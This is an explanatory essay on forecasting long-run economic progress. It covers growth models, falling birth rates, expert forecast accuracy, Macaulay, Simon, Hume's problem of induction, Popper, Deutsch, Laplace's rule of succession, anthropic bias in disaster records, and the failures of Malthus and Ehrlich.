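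The table shows how far these accounts diverge when all of them start at 100 and grow by 2 percent in the first year. In the last two columns, the number of researchers falls by 1 percent a year.

| Year | Exponential | Additive | Hyperbolic | Fewer researchers, ideas equally easy | Fewer researchers, ideas harder (*β* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 122 | 120 | 125 | 121 | 116 |
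| 25 | 164 | 150 | 200 | 156 | 133 |
| 50 | 269 | 200 | infinite | 220 | 150 |
| 100 | 724 | 300 | | 354 | 169 |
| In the long run | no limit | no limit | | 739 | 191 |

After ten years, four of the five paths are within 5 points of each other, which is less than the damage from a serious recession. After a century, the exponential path is more than four times as high as the lowest one. It is hard to choose between the paths by how well they fit recent data, so the choice depends on which account of ideas is right.

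### Falling birth rates

The world's birth rate fell from 3.78 births per hundred people in 1950 to 1.71 in 2025, so researchers can already look for early effects of the decline. NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026) summarises a study by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott. Across countries, one fewer birth per hundred people in 1950 was associated with about 26 percent higher GDP per worker in 2020. Across 722 local labour markets in the United States, the same difference in 1940 was associated with about 16 percent more wage growth between 1960 and 2020. Total output did not differ significantly, so the smaller workforce produced about as much as a larger one would have.

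The researchers think a shortage of workers encouraged companies to save labour. Countries with lower birth rates exported more high-technology goods, took out more patents for automation and computing, and had faster productivity growth. The pattern remained after they allowed for education, urbanization and regional trends. It fits the Malthusian model, in which fewer workers produce more each, but with a stronger response from technology.

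This does not refute Jones, because the study compares places that could all use the same ideas. A country with few births can buy machines invented in other countries, but the world has no outside source of inventions. Even if low birth rates slowed invention everywhere, a comparison between countries would not detect it. The past seventy years also contain few examples of deep population decline. Scott told Straus, in *Andrew Scott on Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, that China's birth rate would fall further than anything in the data, and that he had a hunch its economy would suffer.

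Output per worker also leaves out the growing number of people who have retired. Economists writing on the website Economics Observatory compared growth under projected ageing with growth if the share of working-age people stayed at its 2023 level. Ageing lowers growth in income per person between 2024 and 2050 by about 0.46 percentage points a year in advanced economies and 0.35 in emerging Europe. It raises growth in sub-Saharan Africa, where the share of working-age people is still rising. The calculation leaves out the extra automation that Acemoglu and colleagues found, so it may exaggerate the loss. Even the full loss would only slow growth in a rich country from 2 percent a year to about 1.5 percent.

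Artificial intelligence might replace the missing researchers, since Jones's equation depends on research effort regardless of who supplies it. If AI systems could do every step of research, population would no longer limit the supply of ideas, and growth could accelerate because better AI would do more research. If some steps still needed people or took a fixed amount of time, as a clinical trial does, those steps would slow the rest. GATE, a model that the research group Epoch AI published in 2025, projects growth far above any historical rate once AI automates much of the economy. Most forecasters expect less. The Forecasting Research Institute and its colleagues questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that the median forecast in each group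 was American growth of 2.5 percent a year, compared with long-run official and private forecasts of 1.7 percent. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) reports that they expected 3.5 percent by 2050 if AI progressed extremely rapidly by 2030. Only about 5 percent of the variation in their forecasts came from disagreement over how capable AI would become. The rest came from other sources, including disagreement over what capable AI would do to the economy, which past growth rates do little to settle.

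### Whether experts can do better

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' forecasts were, on average, less accurate than simple statistical rules, including rules that projected the recent rate of change forward. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 specialists over almost two decades and scored them against what happened. On average, the specialists did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability. Those who explained everything through one big idea were the least accurate, especially over longer periods. In *Future Babble*, Dan Gardner used Tetlock's findings to explain how Ehrlich could be so confident and so wrong.

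Most of those forecasts covered only a few years, but in 2023 Tetlock and three colleagues published a test of much longer ones. In 1988 and 1997 they had asked experts for the chances of various events over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose things that change slowly to give the forecasters a fair chance. Specialists in nuclear weapons were better than well-informed generalists at predicting which countries would acquire them. Specialists in national borders were no better than generalists at predicting which borders would change, and accuracy on borders also fell faster as the forecasts reached further ahead.

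Expertise therefore helps with some slow-moving questions, but no study of this kind has yet shown whether world economic growth is one of them. Christensen and colleagues surveyed experts, who gave a range for growth to 2100 similar to the one from the statistical method. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experts had learned what normal growth is from the same twentieth-century record.

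## Arguments over whether past progress is a reason to expect more

Researchers can test how well a trend predicted later data, but only for years that have already passed. Whether the past is a guide to the future is partly a question of logic, and people argued about it before they had good statistics on living standards.

### Macaulay's question

In 1829 Robert Southey, Britain's poet laureate, published a gloomy book about the country's prospects. He suspected that ordinary English people had been happiest in the early sixteenth century, just before the Reformation. In his 1830 review, *Southey*, Thomas Babington Macaulay asked on what principle people who "see nothing but improvement behind us" should expect only deterioration ahead.

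In the full review, which Econlib reprints, Macaulay imagined someone telling the Parliament of 1720, in the middle of a financial crash, that by 1830 London would be twice as large, the death rate would be half as high, and people would be starting to travel without horses. He thought members would have found this as believable as *Gulliver's Travels*, even though it came true. He thought people expect too little change because they mistake the conditions they are used to for necessary ones.

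Just before that comparison, Macaulay had sketched the year 1930, though he insisted that he was not prophesying. He pictured fifty million people in the British Isles, better fed, clothed and housed, and in every house machines built on principles not yet discovered. By 1930 about 49 million people lived in Britain and Ireland, living standards were far higher, and many homes had electricity, generated on a principle Michael Faraday discovered in 1831. Macaulay was wrong that everyone would travel by steam. He also expected the national debt to look trifling. The 1830 debt, about £800 million, equaled only about a year of government revenue in 1930, but the First World War had raised the debt more than ninefold.

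Macaulay's forecast was more accurate than its premise. England had not seen "nothing but improvement", because real day wages fell for almost two centuries after 1440. Southey's case about the sixteenth century was therefore stronger than Macaulay allowed, although Macaulay based his own mainly on longer lives.

Macaulay's question also leaves out other possible futures, such as slower improvement, or steady improvement with a small yearly risk of disaster. He partly acknowledged this. He knew of no people that had clearly gone backwards except through "violent and terrible calamities", such as the fall of Rome, and of no country that was poorer after fifty years of peace and tolerably good government. His optimism therefore depends on how likely calamities and bad governments are. He wrote, "A single breaker may recede; but the tide is evidently coming in," although the long-term trend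 could reverse too.

### Simon's cause

Macaulay attributed progress to a natural tendency of society, while Julian Simon attributed it to ingenuity, which shortages reward through higher prices. In an extract from *The Ultimate Resource* on eCampus, Simon wrote that stocks of natural resources "are not fixed but rather are expanding through human ingenuity". In his view, more people therefore meant more inventors as well as more mouths to feed.

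The repeated failure of claims that progress had ended is a better reason to expect more of it than the length of the trend. Simon's *Does Doom Loom?* (*Reason*, 1984) attacks what he called the turning-point hypothesis, the claim that a long improvement has just ended. He complained that people kept announcing a turning point after a few years of rising prices, though the long decline in prices relative to wages had resumed each time.

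He was right that a few years of data are poor evidence that a trend has turned, but real turns also look like temporary setbacks at first, as the turn in world population growth did in the late 1960s. An optimist who calls every setback temporary needs to say how long one would have to last to count against the theory. His claim about falling prices holds when they are measured relative to wages, but not relative to consumer prices.

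Simon's explanation gives a reason to expect more progress while the number of inventive people grows. But if ingenuity comes from people, a shrinking population should produce fewer ideas, as in Jones's model, and progress would slow.

Two reports from the 1980s extended present trends to 2000 and reached conflicting conclusions. The US government's *Global 2000* report (1980) concluded that if present trends continued, the world in 2000 would be more crowded and polluted, and life for most people would be more precarious. In *The Resourceful Earth* (1984), Simon and the futurist Herman Kahn rewrote that summary, keeping the phrase "if present trends continue" but predicting a less polluted, ecologically more stable world of richer people (the Mercatus Center quotes both versions). By 2000 the average person was richer and better fed, as Simon and Kahn expected, but the world was also warmer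 and had less tropical forest. The two teams disagreed about which past trends mattered and how people would respond to shortages.

### Hume's problem and Russell's chicken

The Scottish philosopher David Hume asked in the eighteenth century what justifies any inference from cases people have seen to cases they have not. Supposing that the sun will not rise tomorrow involves no contradiction. Defending such inferences on the grounds that they have always worked is circular, because the defense relies on the same kind of inference.

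Bertrand Russell restated the problem in "On Induction", a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). He wrote that people have experience of "past futures", times that were once in the future, but none of "future futures". His example was a chicken whose owner feeds it every day of its life and then wrings its neck.

Philosophers have offered several replies to Hume, and *How Not to Know the Principle of Induction* lists some of them. One is that reasoning from experience is part of what people mean by being reasonable. Another, more practical reply is that if any method of prediction works, reasoning from experience will. Russell thought people must either accept a principle of induction as self-evident or give up every expectation about the future, including that bread will nourish them. He added that probability is all anyone should seek.

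The problem of induction favors neither side of the argument about progress. Ehrlich also relied on experience when he assumed that crops would need water and hungry people would die, so a doubt that defeats all predictions from experience defeats his too.

Russell's example of the chicken is a better argument because the chicken could have avoided its mistake if it had known why people keep chickens, instead of only counting meals. His example of the white swan is similar. Someone who has seen only white swans may reasonably expect the next one to be white, but should be less sure if they also know that colour varies within many species.

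The comparison with the chicken fails in one respect, since nobody supplies vaccines or fertilizer to harm people later. But some sources of progress do cause later losses. Burning coal raises output now and warms the climate for centuries, and pumping groundwater increases Punjab's harvests but depletes its aquifer. In such cases a longer run of good years can mean larger losses later, and expecting progress to continue because it has lasted a long time would mislead people as it misled the chicken.

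A run of past successes also supports less confidence about the future than people tend to assume. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what such a run implies for someone who knows only its length and starts with every success rate equally likely. After *n* successes in a row, the chance that the next *m* trials all succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 200 good years, the chance that the next year will be good is 201/202, or 99.5 percent, but the chance that the next 200 will all be good is 201/401, about one half. People know more about the world than the formula assumes, so any confidence beyond this has to come from knowing the causes.

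### Laws, trends and future knowledge

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher of science Karl Popper made the best-known case against predicting the future from history. He used "historicism" to mean theories that claim to predict the course of history from its patterns. Marx was his main target, but he also criticized optimists who believed in a general tendency towards a better and happier state.

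Popper distinguished laws from trends. A law, such as that a certain kind of thread breaks under more than one pound of weight, holds everywhere and at all times. A trend describes one stretch of history and lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. Forecasters who forget the conditions end up believing in what he called "absolute trends", so he advised them to imagine circumstances in which a trend would disappear. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* quotes him writing that the accumulation of machinery and factories, which Marx had treated as a historical tendency, would hardly persist in a rapidly shrinking population. He published that during the fastest population growth in history, but demographers now expect the world population to peak this century.

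According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper thought history could not be predicted the way astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead, because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, while human society is neither. The entry also reports replies, including Hudelson's 1980 argument that Popper had not shown laws of social development to be impossible. In *Historical Laws*, a 1959 review, Herbert Marcuse objected that Popper's category of historicism covered practically every theory that takes history seriously.

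Popper accepted conditional predictions, and much of the case for further progress can be put in that form. For example, a forecaster can predict that incomes will rise if research continues, trade stays open and no great war breaks out, and then examine each condition separately. This claim is weaker than an unconditional forecast of rising incomes, but much easier to check.

Popper's other argument is that nobody can predict the course of history scientifically, because the growth of knowledge strongly affects history and people cannot know today what they will only discover tomorrow. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, illustrates this with Malthus, who could not have foreseen later advances in farming. The example is only partly fair, because Malthus set no date for mass starvation, and the fall in family size that he missed came as much from a change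 in what people wanted as from a discovery. McDonough adds that Popper did not mean to rule out limited economic predictions under stated conditions.

The conclusion is also too strong, because people can sometimes predict overall progress without predicting particular inventions. A physicist cannot predict when any one radioactive atom will decay but can predict very accurately what share of a billion atoms will decay in an hour. Similarly, nobody in 1960 could have described the rice that farmers would plant in 1990, but a breeder could reasonably have expected it to yield more. Such predictions work best when progress comes from thousands of small improvements. They work badly for rare breakthroughs such as Haber's synthesis of ammonia, and they can fail if the number of people looking for improvements changes.

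The British physicist David Deutsch, who admires Popper, drew a hopeful lesson from the same ignorance in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). In Horgan's interview with him, *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he defined optimism as the proposition that all evils are due to a lack of knowledge, and that people can attain that knowledge through reason and science. He reasons, in an extract headed *The Principle of Optimism*, that if the laws of physics permit something, only ignorance of how to do it can stand in the way.

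Times Higher Education's review of *The Beginning of Infinity* explains that Deutsch separates prediction, which rests on present knowledge, from prophecy, which fails to imagine future knowledge. This helps to explain why forecasters of famine and of limits to life expectancy were so often too gloomy. They could list the problems they saw but not solutions that nobody had thought of. Forecasters also leave out problems that nobody has thought of. Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 as safe gases for refrigerators, and nobody realized until 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer. Deutsch agrees that solving problems creates new ones, according to Physics Today's review of the book, which calls his conclusions often sweeping.

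So his optimism is not a forecast. He attributes past failures to people not knowing enough "in time", and a forecast has to get the timing right. Antibiotics came about a century too late to save Nathan Rothschild. A civilization could likewise suffer an irreversible disaster that it would have learned to prevent fifty years later.

### Disasters missing from the record

Suppose a disaster bad enough to end the long rise in living standards has a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year. The chance of getting through 200 years without it is 82 percent (0.999^200). People should therefore expect to see two good centuries whether or not the danger exists.

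Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, supports only a weak conclusion. The table compares each level of risk with no risk, for someone who initially considers the two equally likely.

| Risk per year | Chance of 200 quiet years | Chance that the risk is real, after 200 quiet years | Chance of disaster in the next 100 years, if the risk is real |
|---|---|---|---|
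| 0.01% | 98% | 49.5% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 82% | 45% | 10% |
| 1% | 13% | 12% | 63% |
| 2% | 2% | 2% | 87% |

Two hundred years without a disaster are strong evidence against a risk of 2 percent a year. They do little to rule out a risk of 0.1 percent a year, which would still mean a one-in-ten chance of disaster in the coming century. Ruling out a risk that small with 95 percent confidence would take about 3,000 years without a disaster. The record is shorter for dangers that people have created recently. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and at a risk of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of surviving that long is 92 percent.

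The last two centuries included two world wars, the influenza of 1918 and China's famine, and living standards recovered each time. That is good evidence that progress can survive disasters of that size, but weak evidence that it would survive much larger ones.

Disasters that kill everyone are also hard to judge from the past, because nobody would be left to record them. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) shows the effect with a simple model. If 1,000 planets like the earth each had a 50 percent chance of a huge volcanic eruption in a given period, about 500 would have one. If intelligent life survived such an eruption one time in ten, it would remain on 50 of those planets and on the 500 that escaped. Only 50 of these 550 planets, or 9 percent, would have an eruption in their past. Scientists on these planets who took that share for the true risk would put it 5.5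 times too low. If nobody ever survived such an eruption, scientists would find no past eruptions on any planet, whatever the risk.

The correction applies to asteroid impacts, giant eruptions and nearby exploding stars, where researchers rely largely on the earth's own record. They can reduce the bias with evidence from elsewhere, such as counts of exploding stars in other galaxies and craters on the moon, which last far longer than those on earth. Ćirković and colleagues also criticized physicists who had argued that particle colliders must be safe because the earth has survived more violent natural collisions for 4.5 billion years. Even if such collisions could destroy planets, physicists would exist only on planets that had survived. Max Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this mistake by using the ages of planets. If such disasters were common, observers would mostly live on planets that formed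 early. The earth formed fairly late, which suggests a rate below one in a billion years.

Some people argue that humanity's survival is evidence that the risk of extinction was low, even though nobody would be here to observe the alternative. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have lived to observe anything else, yet would be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. Whether survival counts as evidence makes little difference over 200 years. Someone who starts out 50 percent confident that the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1 percent, rather than close to zero, would stay at 50 percent if survival counts for nothing and drop to 45 percent if it counts in full. It makes an enormous difference over the roughly 300,000 years that humans have existed, because surviving that long at 0.1 percent a year would be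 close to impossible. But that record covers only natural dangers, since the man-made ones are new.

### "The last warnings were wrong"

Macaulay made an early version of the argument that past progress is a reason to expect more. He listed the politicians and writers who had declared the country ruined by government spending in 1640 and 1660, and by public debts of £50 million, £140 million and £240 million in the century that followed. Britain had since grown rich enough to pay off the £240 million debt several times over. His list is good evidence that another warning of the same kind deserved little trust, because the people who warned about debt had all compared a growing debt with the income of the day and left out the growth of income.

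The failures of Malthus's and Ehrlich's forecasts are evidence about later warnings that resemble theirs. Suppose a forecasting method is equally likely to be good, and right 60 percent of the time, or poor, and right 5 percent of the time. A warning it produces has about a 33 percent chance of being right. After two failures, the chance that the method is good drops from 50 percent to 15, and the chance that its next warning is right falls to 13 percent. That is a large loss of trust, but 13 percent is still a lot when the warning concerns millions of deaths. The two failures don't change the odds for a warning reached by a different method.

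Ehrlich extended trends in births and harvests to forecast famine, and was wrong, but his warning about DDT rested on measurements of how the chemical builds up in animals, and was right. Climate scientists of his generation also did well. Zeke Hausfather and three colleagues reported in 2020 that, of 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007, ten matched the observed warming, and 14 did after correction for actual emissions of greenhouse gases and other pollution.

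Anyone can also compile a list of failed warnings by leaving out the ones that came true. A fair list would include the chemists' 1974 warning about the ozone layer and many scientists' warnings of a pandemic before 2020. The inference that new warnings will fail would be weaker if someone had listed warnings before their outcomes were known and a good share had come true. No such list covers warnings in general. Until one does, the useful check on a new warning is whether it repeats the mistakes of the old ones by assuming that parents will not have fewer children, farmers will not change their methods, or prices will not affect what people use. Brown's 1995 forecast about China's grain imports was open to that objection. A warning about carbon dioxide mostly is not, because the gas traps heat whatever people expect, though a forecast of how much harm the heat will do depends on how people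 respond.

### "They were only early"

Defenders of Malthus and Ehrlich sometimes concede that the predicted dates were wrong but argue that catastrophe is only delayed, because population cannot grow forever on a finite planet. The Ehrlichs' own view that *The Population Bomb* was too optimistic is a version of this argument.

Population growth must stop eventually, but not necessarily because of famine. It can end because people have smaller families, which is how it is ending now. The defence also has no date for the famine, so no event could refute it.

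The absence of famine on the scale Ehrlich predicted is evidence against a high risk but is consistent with a low one. If the chance of such a famine had been 50 percent in each decade from 1970, the chance of five decades without one would have been about 3 percent. At 5 percent a decade, it would have been 77 percent. Someone who now says Ehrlich was early, meaning that the risk was always small but real, is no longer defending the claim that made his book famous.

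If the forecast were wrong only about timing, food per person should be falling, food prices should be rising relative to wages, and death rates in poor countries should be slowly rising. Since the 1960s, cereal output per person has risen by about a third, and death rates have fallen. But aquifers are shrinking, warming has slowed the growth of farm productivity, and a larger share of people were undernourished in 2024 than before the pandemic. These trends support a warning that hunger could increase, which is different from saying that an increase was inevitable.

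The defence of Malthus's and Ehrlich's forecasts would be much stronger if harvests per person fell for several years across more than one continent, in peacetime and with food prices rising. The part of the defence about population would fail if the population peaked this century while food per person was still rising, because there would then be fewer people to feed each year.
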